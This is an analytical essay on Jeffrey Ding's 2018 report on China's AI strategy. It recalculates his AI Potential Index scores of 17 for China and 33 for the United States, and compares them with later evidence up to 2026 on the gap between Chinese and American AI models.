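# Jeffrey Ding's "Deciphering China's AI Dream" (2018) and its AI Potential Index

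## The report and the beliefs it disputed

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* is a report on China's strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) by Jeffrey Ding, who was then a researcher at the University of Oxford. It was published in March 2018, eight months after the Chinese government announced its goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ding built the report around four common beliefs about this effort that he called myths and set out to correct. In his best-known response to them, he scored China at 17 and the United States at 33 on his AI Potential Index, which estimates a country's share of the world's total AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100.

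Ding was born in Shanghai and grew up in Iowa City from the age of three. He studied economics, worked at the US State Department and Hong Kong's Legislative Council, and went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar in international relations, according to the podcast interview *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020). At Oxford he worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (now usually called GovAI), which Allan Dafoe, a scholar of the international politics of AI, founded in 2018. The centre was part of the Future of Humanity Institute until it became an independent non-profit in 2021. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. Its purpose was to bring philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists together to work on large questions about humanity's future, including the dangers of advanced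 AI. This setting probably explains why a report mostly about industrial policy also deals with AI safety.

Ding's evidence came from his own translations of Chinese texts on AI policy, figures published by consultancies and market researchers, and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. One of the texts he translated was a November 2017 book on national AI strategy by researchers at the internet company Tencent and at a state institute under China's industry ministry. He warned that published estimates of the same quantity could differ widely. The conversations are harder to check. A few footnotes thank a named colleague for a point, and one relies on an unnamed source who knew about an international standards committee's discussions.

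### The 2017 plan and the "Sputnik moment"

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. Two professors who advised on China's later AI plan called the match a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into building up its space programme. Ding collected other signs of the shock. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the Chinese equivalent of Google, reached their 2016 high just after the match. In April military thinkers attended a workshop on what the result meant for command and decision-making. When AlphaGo later played Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, the government banned the country's media from covering the match.

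On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 plan). It has three stages, each with a target for the "core" AI industry and another for related industries.

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | AI-related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over RMB 150 billion (USD 22.5 billion) | over RMB 1 trillion |
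| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | over RMB 400 billion (USD 60.3 billion) | over RMB 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Be the world's primary AI innovation centre | over RMB 1 trillion (USD 150.8 billion) | over RMB 10 trillion |

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) rendered these figures as the "scale" of each industry. Ding thought "gross output" was more precise, meaning an industry's sales to final users plus its sales to other industries. The wording matters when comparing the targets with a forecast of the AI market, because gross output can count a component once when its maker sells it and again in the price of the finished product. Core companies, roughly, make general-purpose technology such as chips, basic software and computer vision, while related companies apply it in products like smart vehicles and robots. Ding based this interpretation on an earlier government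 plan and admitted that the line between the two was fuzzy. One market research firm had estimated the industry's gross output for 2017 at about RMB 15 billion, so if the State Council was working from a similar figure, it was asking for a tenfold increase in three years.

Despite these ambitious targets, the State Council conceded in the same document, according to the DigiChina translation, that China's overall level of AI development was still behind that of developed countries. It listed gaps including major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Some of the translators were also sceptical about the plan's method. Rogier Creemers, in his part of Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), likened the plan to a list for Santa, with little insight into how to reach its goals except by spending money, though he expected the government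 to spend a good deal.

The plan's dates made more of an impression in Washington than its admissions. On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told a security conference that he had read the plan and found it simple. According to the transcript in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. His 2025 claim goes further than the Chinese text, which refers to a world-leading level that year only for "some technologies and applications". Schmidt recalled how Sputnik had led to NASA and said, "This is that moment." Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who was in the audience, agreed that the country needed a national strategy but doubted that it could wait for the public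 to become alarmed. "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017).

### The four myths and Ding's answers

Ding divided the report into four parts and took up one belief in each.

1. Context: the belief that the 2017 plan was the starting point of China's AI planning. Ding replied that the plan formalised work already under way. The city of Tianjin had announced a USD 5 billion fund for the AI industry a month earlier, the central government had made AI a "megaproject" in February 2017, and the official emphasis on home-grown frontier technology went back to a fifteen-year science plan issued in 2006.
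2. Components: the belief that China's approach is top-down and monolithic. Ding accepted that the central government gives important guidance, but he argued that ministries, private companies, academic laboratories and local governments were all pursuing interests of their own.
3. Capabilities: the belief that China is winning an AI arms race. Ding's answer was that China may not define "winning" as Americans do, and that by his index its capabilities were about half those of the United States.
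4. Consequences: the belief that people in China hardly discuss the ethics and safety of AI. Ding pointed to the Tencent book, whose authors called for "strong regulations", and to Chinese researchers who were helping to translate an international report on ethical design. He found no consensus among them.

Ding later said more about the first of these. He told Wiblin and Harris that many Western observers thought they had to catch up with China in national planning, while the Chinese strategists he read thought China was behind, because the Obama administration had issued three papers on AI in 2016 and Japan already had a series of plans for robotics. The Tencent book partly supports this. It describes the United States as defending a lead, and the title of its chapter on China refers to moving from "running after" to "setting the pace".

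The second and third parts of the report are organized around four inputs to AI development, which Ding called drivers. Hardware means the chips that train and run AI algorithms. Data means what the algorithms learn from, such as records of what users do on their phones. Research and algorithms covers scientists and the new methods they devise. The commercial AI ecosystem consists of the companies that develop and sell AI and the investment in them. Ding first traced how Chinese policy affected each driver, then looked for figures that would show China's share of the world total for each.

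Ding knew that the drivers were not independent. Better chips had improved the performance of algorithms, and new algorithms had made it possible to spread work over many processors at once. No one knew how much each driver mattered, and AI experts surveyed on the subject in 2016 did not agree. The most serious argument against Ding starts from this uncertainty.

### The case that China was ahead, or soon would be

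Qi Lu, a former senior executive at Microsoft who became chief operating officer of Baidu, thought that one driver, data, would be decisive. In an interview with Y Combinator (2017), an American investor in startups, he said that earlier waves of computing rewarded whoever had the best engineers, because engineers wrote the programs. But a million great engineers could not write by hand a system that understands speech or recognises objects, since it has to learn from examples. Data therefore becomes "a primary means of production", as land was in the agricultural era. Because Chinese policy makes some kinds of data much easier to acquire and use, China has what Lu called a structural advantage, which does not depend on having better engineers. He expected the effect to show first in self-driving cars, which he thought China would put on the road in larger numbers than other countries within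 three to five years.

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, took the same idea further in his book *AI Superpowers*. He argued that AI was moving from an age of discovery, which favours brilliant researchers, to an age of implementation, in which competent engineers with a lot of data do well enough; Fortune (2018) reviewed the book in those terms. At an Asia House conference in Singapore, Lee said that China had 50 times as many mobile payments as the United States and 10 times as many takeaway meals, each of which leaves a record. He also predicted that China's business AI could overtake America's in as little as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*. The book appeared in September 2018, six months after Ding's report, but Ding already knew the argument, since he cited a December 2017 paper in which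 Lee and a co-author had compared mobile payments in the two countries.

Ding agreed that China led in data but questioned how long the advantage would last and how far it would reach. In January 2018 the government had released a national standard on personal information that one American analyst considered more onerous than the European Union's data protection rules. China also restricted the flow of data out of the country, which kept a large domestic supply for Chinese companies but could leave them out if firms elsewhere began to pool data across borders. These doubts were reasonable, but in early 2018 neither was evidence that Chinese companies were short of data.

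Funding, like data, seemed to favor China. The research firm CB Insights found that AI startups worldwide had raised USD 15.2 billion in 2017, and that Chinese startups' share had risen from 11.3 percent to almost half in one year, as Ouyang (2018) reported in *Nation takes big strides in funding AI firms*. China's share was 48 percent and the United States' was 38 percent. Some of the money went into chips, where the State Council had admitted a weakness. Two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Horizon, raised USD 100 million each, according to Peng (2018), in *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding*. However, a share of one year's funding is an unreliable measure because a few very large investments can change it. The Verge's *China Overtakes US in AI Startup Funding* (2018) warned that this was not a straightforward victory when measured by the number of deals instead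 of dollars. Over the five years to 2016, Chinese AI companies had raised USD 2.6 billion and American ones USD 17.2 billion, according to figures that Ding also used.

None of these men said that China was already ahead in everything. Lu thought that research of the kind done at DeepMind and OpenAI was unlikely to happen in China for quite a few years. Lee granted that the United States led in research. Schmidt's own forecast was milder than his summary of the plan. He expected the American lead to last about five more years, with the two countries "possibly" level at the end, and he found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. (Breaking Defense reported him as saying in the same talk that China would catch up in about five years and then pass the United States "extremely quickly", but in the CNAS transcript those two words describe the catching up.) The analyst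 Gregory Allen, writing in CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), likewise based his argument on where each country was heading. He wrote that China's efforts looked equal to the task and that the United States was "swimming in the wrong direction".

### What divides the two positions

The belief that Ding rebutted in the third part of his report was cruder than the one his strongest opponents held. But people did hold the cruder belief. More than a year after the report, Vanian's *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) still described China being close to leading the world in AI as conventional wisdom, and presented Ding as the dissenter. However, a score for early 2018 cannot refute Schmidt, who was talking about 2022. Judging whether China was catching up, and how fast, requires figures from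 later years.

Lu, Lee and Ding could all accept every number in the report and still disagree about which country was stronger, because they differ on what to measure. Lu and Lee would give the most weight to data and the spread of working products, which would make China's weakness in fundamental research matter little. Ding weighted his four drivers equally because there was no agreed alternative, and under that weighting a lead in data cannot make up for a shortage of chips and scientists.

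Ding also differed from Schmidt and Work over who directs China's AI development. Schmidt and Work treated the 2017 plan as a statement of what China was going to do, and wanted an American plan in response. Ding saw many actors responding to broad signals from Beijing. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, in their part of Creemers and colleagues' analysis, similarly expected private companies to make China a leader in several applications by 2030, whether or not the plan was the reason. Lu, who had an interest in saying so, told Y Combinator that Baidu worked with the government where both sides gained and otherwise pursued the market. Schmidt was right to read the plan as a timetable if the state can command Chinese companies, but if the system works as Ding described, the plan's dates are weak evidence of what those companies will achieve.

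## How the AI Potential Index produced 17 for China and 33 for the United States

Nobody can measure AI capability directly, so Ding used eight proxies, countable figures that stand in for it. He expressed China's and the United States' figures for each proxy as a percentage of the world total. When a driver had more than one proxy, he averaged them first, so each of the four drivers made up a quarter of the final score regardless of how many proxies it had. Ding published the following numbers.

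| Driver | Proxy measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Market share in semiconductor production (2015) | 4% | 50% |
| | Funding for makers of FPGA chips (2017) | 7.6% (USD 34.4 million) | 42.4% (USD 192.5 million) |
| | *Driver average* | *5.8* | *46.2* |
| Data | Mobile users (2016) | 20.0% (1.4 billion) | 5.5% (416.7 million) |
| Research and algorithms | Number of AI experts | 13.1% (39,200) | 26.2% (78,700) |
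| | Presentations at the AAAI conference (2015) | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| | *Driver average* | *16.8* | *37.3* |
| Commercial AI ecosystem | Share of the world's AI companies (2017) | 23% | 42% |
| | Investment in AI companies (2012–2016) | 6.6% (USD 2.6 billion) | 43.4% (USD 17.2 billion) |
| | Equity funding for AI startups (2017) | 48% | 38% |
| | *Driver average* | *25.9* | *41.1* |

The index is the average of the four drivers:

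- China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17.1
- United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 32.5

Ding rounded these to 17 and 33. China's score is 0.53 of the American one, which is where his "about half" comes from.

Each score is a share of the world total, so the other 50 points belong to the rest of the world. A share is a poor guide to quality, because a small country with excellent researchers would score low, and China's score could fall while its AI improved if other countries improved faster. The eight figures count chips, phones, people, companies, money and conference presentations. The presentations come closest to measuring results, but none of the figures measures how well any AI system works.

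### How much data would have to count

Ding thought the index was useful for testing arguments like Qi Lu's, that China's lead in data would outweigh its other weaknesses. Suppose data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers. The other three add up to 48.5 for China and 124.6 for the United States, so the two countries are level when

20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

This gives 14.5*w* = 76.1, and *w* is about 5.25.

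Ding reached the same point less directly. He multiplied the data driver by *x*, divided the other three drivers by *x*, and found that the totals matched when *x* was about 2.29. Since data had to more than double while the others more than halved, he wrote that data would have to be "over four times" as important as each of the other drivers. That is correct but a little low, because the ratio between the two weights is *x* squared, which is 5.25 again.

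With that weight, data would make up 64 percent of the index instead of 25 percent, and both countries would score about 18.6. The United States would lose almost 14 points. China's score would hardly change, because its 20 percent share of mobile users is not far above its average of 16.2 on the other drivers.

The 64 percent threshold does not necessarily count against Lu, since someone who shares his view of data might readily accept it, and Ding claimed only that the index could clarify the hypothesis. The threshold also depends heavily on using phones to measure data. Using mobile payments, which Ding mentioned in a note to his table, would have lowered it. If, for illustration, China made half of the world's mobile payments and the United States 1 percent, in line with Kai-Fu Lee's ratio of 50 to 1, data would need to count about 1.6 times as much as each of the other drivers for the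 scores to be equal, which is a fairly moderate position.

Ding also included a counterargument, which he credited to the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, that future algorithms may need less ready-made data, since robots, for example, can train in simulation. He returned to this in a later podcast, McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, with Lu's own example of self-driving cars. He said he believed that Waymo had driven more simulated miles than real ones in the previous year.

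### The weakest figures

Ding used mobile users as a substitute for each country's share of the world's data because he found estimates for China but no matching ones for the United States. The president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences put China's share at 20 percent by 2020, and a consultancy put it at 30 percent by 2030. The World Bank series he used instead counts subscriptions, so it gives the United States 416.7 million "users" in a population of about 320 million. His percentages for the two countries also imply different world totals, 7.0 billion for China and 7.6 billion for the United States. This inconsistency does not affect the result, because using the larger total for both lowers China's share to 18.5 percent and its score still rounds to 17.

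A more important problem is that a phone's location does not determine who gets its data, since American companies collect data from users all over the world. Ding noted that a better measure would account for this and for the trouble those companies had moving European data to the United States. If the American share of data had equalled China's 20 percent, China's score would have been 47 percent of the American score.

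In the hardware driver, the funding figures for FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture) cover just four companies, two in each country. The table dates the figures to 2017, but Ding's source gave no period, and when he checked he thought they were probably everything the companies had raised since they were founded. FPGAs are also an odd choice because elsewhere in the report Ding called graphics processing units (GPUs) the best option for training AI algorithms. Four of the ten leading American chip-makers specialised in GPUs and none of the Chinese ten did, yet the index has no separate measure for them. Nor does it have one for supercomputers, where China had almost caught up, with 31.8 percent of the world's 500 fastest machines in June 2017 compared with 33.6 percent for the United States. Ding thought that supercomputers might become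 more relevant to AI later, which is perhaps why he left them out.

Ding warned that the research figures, which came from the leading annual AI conference AAAI, might already be out of date. China's share of presentations had risen from 12.1 percent in 2010 to 20.5 percent in 2015, and he had no figures for the next two years. The number of experts probably overstates China's strength, because it counts newcomers the same as veterans. Nearly half of AI researchers in the United States had more than ten years' experience, compared with a quarter of those in China. China therefore had about half as many experts as the United States, but only about a quarter as many with that much experience. Ding later told Vanian that there was no standard for counting AI specialists, and that some workers in China who claimed the expertise might have only an associate or technical certificate.

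Ding wrote that China's commercial AI ecosystem was around a quarter of the size of the American one, but in the index's commercial driver China averaged 25.9 and the United States 41.1, a ratio of 63 percent. Most of the difference comes from startup funding in 2017, the only year China was ahead. That year has as much weight in the average as the previous five years combined. Without it, the ratio would be 35 percent. Some of the evidence that Ding discussed but did not include in the index would have lowered the ratio further. CB Insights' list of 100 promising AI companies had 39 American startups and 3 Chinese ones. American buyers made 66 of the 79 takeovers of AI companies between 2012 and July 2017, and Baidu made 3.

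The investment figures were also disputed. The 6.6 percent in the table comes from the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese research body. Ding also quoted a report by Tencent and the startup database IT Juzi that put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI funding at 33.18 percent and American companies' share at 51.1 percent, though the period it covers is unclear.

### What happens when the inputs change

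Ding published only the first row of the table below. The other rows are recalculations from figures in his report.

| Version | China | United States | China's score as a share of the American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.1 | 32.5 | 0.53 |
| Without the data driver | 16.2 | 41.5 | 0.39 |
| China's commercial sector set at a quarter of the American one | 13.2 | 32.5 | 0.41 |
| Without FPGA funding | 16.7 | 33.5 | 0.50 |
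| IT Juzi and Tencent shares for investment in AI companies | 19.3 | 33.2 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean of the four drivers | 15.0 | 25.0 | 0.60 |
| Supercomputers added as a third hardware proxy | 19.3 | 31.5 | 0.61 |

The index combines the four drivers with a geometric mean, which multiplies the four numbers and takes the fourth root. One very low number pulls the whole score down, which roughly accounts for how the drivers depend on each other. An ordinary average would treat them as substitutes, so a country with no chips could make up for it with enough phones. The geometric mean lowers China's score because of its weakness in chips, but it lowers the United States' score more because of its 5.5 percent share of mobile users.

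The United States stays well ahead in every version, with China's score ranging from 39 to 61 percent of the American one. "About half" is a fair summary of the inputs Ding had. But every version assumes that a country's share of the inputs can stand for its capability, and changing the weights cannot test that assumption.

### From "about half" to "half as good"

Soon after the report appeared, Axios misrepresented its scores in an April 2018 headline, "Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says." The scores measure each country's share of a world total, not how well its AI systems work. The article also said that the United States led on every AI metric except the volume of data. This is true of the four drivers but not of the eight proxies, since China led in startup funding in 2017. Ding did not rely on the ratio in his comments to Axios. He said that some of the rhetoric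 about Chinese advances was "overblown" and that the United States still had significant advantages in talent and hardware.

Others used the result more carefully or did not use it at all. Vanian's 2019 article did not mention the index. Wiblin and Harris repeated that China had about half of America's capabilities, but they called the measure imperfect and used it only to reject the idea that China had already overtaken the United States. The McKinsey podcast's host called the 2018 report "a bit of a seminal paper" and then asked about data rather than the score.

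In 2019 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, compared countries in six categories and also put the United States first and China second, so the order of the two did not depend on Ding's particular choice of drivers. China fell behind the European Union, however, when the think tank adjusted for the size of each labour force. Ding's index makes no such adjustment, so China's large population raises its score, most obviously in the count of mobile users.

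### Ding's second thoughts

Some of the most direct criticism of the index came from Ding himself. On 7 June 2019 he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. Air Force Times' *Will China leapfrog the US in AI on the back of commercial technology?* (2019) quoted him as saying that China had been "hyped as an AI superpower poised to overtake the U.S." The commission had asked him to assess China's national AI capabilities, as he had set out to do in 2018, but this time he did not give an overall score.

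His written testimony, *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divides the subject in three ways:

- by scientific and technological inputs and outputs;
- by layer of the industry, from the foundation layer through the technology layer to the application layer;
- by subdomain, such as computer vision, predictive intelligence and natural language processing.

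Ding called the difficulty behind this the "AI abstraction problem", the habit of talking about AI as though it were one thing that a country has more or less of. He still concluded that China was not about to overtake the United States.

He explained the layers in a talk, "Re-deciphering China's AI Dream", at an effective altruism conference in London in October 2019. Wiblin and Harris included an extract with their interview. The bottom layer is open-source software frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which programmers use to build AI systems. The middle layer is algorithms that companies license to one another, and the top layer is finished products such as smart speakers. Ding cited a white paper's finding that American companies had developed 66 percent of the frameworks. He argued that this gave those companies a lasting advantage, because outside users improve the software and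 engineers who are used to it want to work for its makers. The index could not measure this advantage, since none of its eight proxies concerns software. Dividing AI by subdomain matters for a similar reason. Chinese companies have good reason to be ahead in processing Chinese, but that lead is weak evidence of how well they process English.

In the same talk, Ding showed the index, repeated its finding that China had about half of America's capabilities, and said, "I think this is not a good approximation." He added that he had meant it to give an overall picture of what a country could do if it devoted all its resources to building advanced AI. That explanation fits the word "potential" in the index's name and the inputs, which are mostly things a country could draw on. It fits the 2018 report less well, because there Ding introduced the index as part of an assessment of the "current state"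 of China's capabilities and wrote that they were about half of America's.

In the interview, recorded at the same conference and published in February 2020, Ding said that people at the Centre for the Governance of AI had debated whether to release the index at all. He most wanted to change the mobile users proxy, because the number of people with phones had no meaningful effect on which country would get ahead in, for instance, autonomous vehicles. He now thought that any comparison had to begin by separating AI into subdomains.

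In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), Ding argued that measures of a country's ability to produce new inventions are misleading without attention to diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. The 2018 index has almost nothing on diffusion. It counts the companies that sell AI but not the factories, hospitals and shops that use it. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding cited an average cloud computing adoption rate of over 85 percent among American firms in 2018, more than double the rate among Chinese firms. Many companies would get their AI through cloud services, so cloud adoption was arguably a better sign of who could use AI than the number of phones.

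In the original report, Ding acknowledged the index's weaknesses, calling it a "first-cut estimate" and a "rough-guess measure", and said that some things, such as exceptional research talent and the quality of data, could not be quantified. He defended it as a way to test arguments, because readers who disagreed with his weights could change them. This is a good defence. Anyone who thinks data will decide the contest can work out how much more weight it would need to change the result, though the answer depends on how data is measured.

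Ding wrote that the specific numbers mattered less than "their relative sizes and differences". This is hard to accept, since the relative sizes change when one proxy replaces another. But he only needed to show which country scored higher to counter the belief that China was winning. He also suggested calculating the index for earlier years and projecting the trend. He did not do this in the report, although some of his figures, such as China's rising share of AAAI presentations and of the fastest supercomputers, already showed the gap closing.

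## Does later evidence support the finding that China had half the US capability?

It was reasonable to say in early 2018 that China had about half of America's AI resources, but it is not in 2026. Most estimates now put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. China's resources range from a small fraction of America's in private investment to near parity in highly cited research.

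### The estimate for 2018

Most of Ding's figures came from 2012 to 2017, so figures from the next two years are a useful check. *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (Castro and McLaughlin, 2021) collected several for the Center for Data Innovation, and the results vary widely by measure. Chinese researchers published 24,929 AI papers in 2018, and Americans published 16,233. But in 2019 American papers received 40 percent more citations than the world average for similar work, while Chinese papers received 20 percent fewer. China had 398 AI companies that had raised at least USD 1 million, compared with 2,130 in the United States.

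China's figures range from about 0.19 times the American figure for funded companies to 1.54 times for papers. Ding's 0.53 falls within that range, which is about as much support as such figures can give. They also suggest that he slightly overrated China's commercial sector. Chinese AI companies raised 80 percent as much as American ones in 2017 and 2018 but only about 40 percent as much in 2019, so the 2017 funding boom that raised China's score did not last.

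None of this measures how well the two countries' systems worked. The closest evidence is a 2023 interview in which Ding said that Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A delay that long makes it unlikely that China was level with the US in 2018, but it cannot confirm a ratio of one half, because the delay that corresponds to a given ratio of resources depends on how fast the leader is growing. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by the Stanford University institute HAI. At that rate, a country with half the leader's computing capacity is seven months behind, while at 20 percent a year it would be almost four years behind.

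### The four drivers in 2025 and 2026

The table compares Ding's results with the nearest recent figures, most of which are from Stanford HAI. Citing the Stanford HAI survey, MeriTalk (2026) reported that US private AI investment reached USD 285.9 billion in 2025, and The Next Web (2026) reported that this was 23 times the Chinese figure.

| Driver | China's share of the US score in Ding's index | Recent measure | China | United States | China's share of the US figure |
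|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.13 | Data centres (2025) | 449 | 5,427 | 0.08 |
| Data | 3.64 | No comparable measure | – | – | – |
| Research and algorithms | 0.45 | Papers among the 100 most cited (2024) | 41 | 46 | 0.89 |
| Commercial AI ecosystem | 0.63 | Notable AI models (2025) | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| | | Private AI investment (2025) | about USD 12 billion | USD 285.9 billion | 0.04 |

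Averaging these into a new index score would be a mistake, because one driver has no usable figure and the count of data centres doesn't reflect their size.

Hardware is still China's weakest driver, though it is hard to say by how much. Stanford HAI put the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Chips designed by Nvidia provided over 60 percent of that capacity, Google's and Amazon's provided most of the rest, and those of the Chinese company Huawei provided a small but growing share. Chinese companies use foreign chips too, so these shares don't measure how much computing capacity China has. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually goes six months between major releases, but expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing overseas, according to The Business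 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery firm, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

A country's share of the world's chips is also a poor guide to the quality of its best model, and a shortage of chips has held Chinese models back less than Ding's method would imply. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. The American company xAI used an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, which scored 138.7. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used about a ninetieth as many to train R1, which was released a month earlier and scored 139.3. Some of R1's strength probably came from reasoning at length before answering, which moves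 some of the computing from training to use.

Ding's hardware proxies are of little use now. Ding counted funding for makers of FPGAs, but Stanford HAI's list of the chips behind notable models includes Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs and no FPGAs. Ding also used shares of the semiconductor market, which reveal little about who can obtain AI chips, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones. Counting supercomputers would not have worked better. Castro and McLaughlin found that China had 214 of the 500 fastest and the United States had 113, at a time when American companies still led in designing AI chips.

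Ding's only measure of data, the number of mobile users, is irrelevant to language models. These models are trained mostly on text, much of it from the public web, which a lab can collect no matter where its customers live. Stanford HAI also found that recent improvements came increasingly from cleaning and selecting data rather than gathering more.

User data may matter again in a different form, however. *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu that assesses the gap between Chinese and American models, attributes part of the American lead to records of the work people around the world do with American products. The companies can train their next models on what succeeds. This is close to Qi Lu's argument that data would be decisive, except that the United States has the advantage.

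In research, China has almost caught up on the measure in the table. In 2021, 64 of the year's 100 most cited AI papers had an American author and 33 had a Chinese one, a ratio of 0.52. The American count then fell every year. But published papers now leave out much of the most important work. Companies made over 90 percent of the notable models of 2025, yet the number of their papers among the 100 most cited fell from 17 in 2021 to 6 in 2024, and the leading American labs no longer disclose how they train their best systems. The conference presentations Ding used have the same problem. His count of experts is still relevant, and Stanford HAI reported that the United States had more AI talent than any other country, although the number of researchers and developers moving there had fallen 89 percent since 2017.

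The two commercial measures have moved in opposite directions. According to a summary by Fudan University, the United States released 61 notable models in 2023 and 40 in 2024, while China released 15 in each year. China's 30 in 2025 was a large rise. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand and revises the list, so small changes mean little. Over roughly the same period, China's private AI investment fell from about 40 percent of the American figure in 2019 to about 4 percent. Private investment leaves out state money, but it is no longer a good proxy for the ability to build models.

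### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Comparing models directly avoids most of these difficulties. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar result. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind leading US models, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's estimate is more convincing, even though the US government has a stake in the answer. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, included two non-public ones, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that it was running the model properly.

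CAISI's scores imply that the eight-month gap is a large difference in capability. In its statistical model, every 200 points of ability triples an AI's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task nine times in ten, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 42 percent of the time. The difference was small in competition mathematics, where the two scored 100 and 97 percent on one test. It was much larger on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language (78 and 44 percent) and on abstract puzzles (79 and 46 percent).

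Stanford HAI found that the best American model led by just 2.7 percent in March 2026, but this much-quoted figure measures something different from Ding's index. It appears to come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The Next Web gave the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the lower score, but the percentage means very little because ratings of this kind have no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Voters also mostly judge ordinary conversation rather than long and difficult work.

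Chinese models improved further over the summer. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June, when the company released a stronger model. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent.

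The American and British governments reached a less dramatic conclusion when they tested Kimi K3 on hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the newest leading models. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of the gap widening again, with Chinese models lagging by up to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one).

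Some of the disagreement comes from how analysts calculate the lag. Labs release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing a Chinese model with the next American model above or below it will either overstate or understate the gap. scaling01 prefers to compare trend lines, as CAISI does.

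A lag in months also doesn't show how much China's progress depends on the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese labs achieve with domestic chips, talent and data from what they get through distillation, smuggled chips and other American sources. This matters for an index of potential like Ding's because, if American sources account for much of the progress, China's independent potential is lower than its models' scores suggest. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the American share.

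### Open-weight models and Ding's 2023 remarks

Some of what Ding said in June 2023 was soon out of date. He said that open-source techniques, which let outside developers find faults and add capabilities, "aren't available to Chinese companies right now." Presumably he meant that Chinese companies could not draw on a community of developers around their own models. He cannot have meant programming tools, because he said in the same interview that the vast majority of Chinese researchers used American open-source frameworks.

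Chinese companies specialise in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs private. Huxiu cited a finding by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, that Chinese ones made up about 41 percent of the world's downloads over the past year. In November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the global frontier of open-weight AI. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best private ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. That average is not specific to China, but Chinese labs make the strongest open-weight models, so it is a reasonable lower estimate of the Chinese lag.

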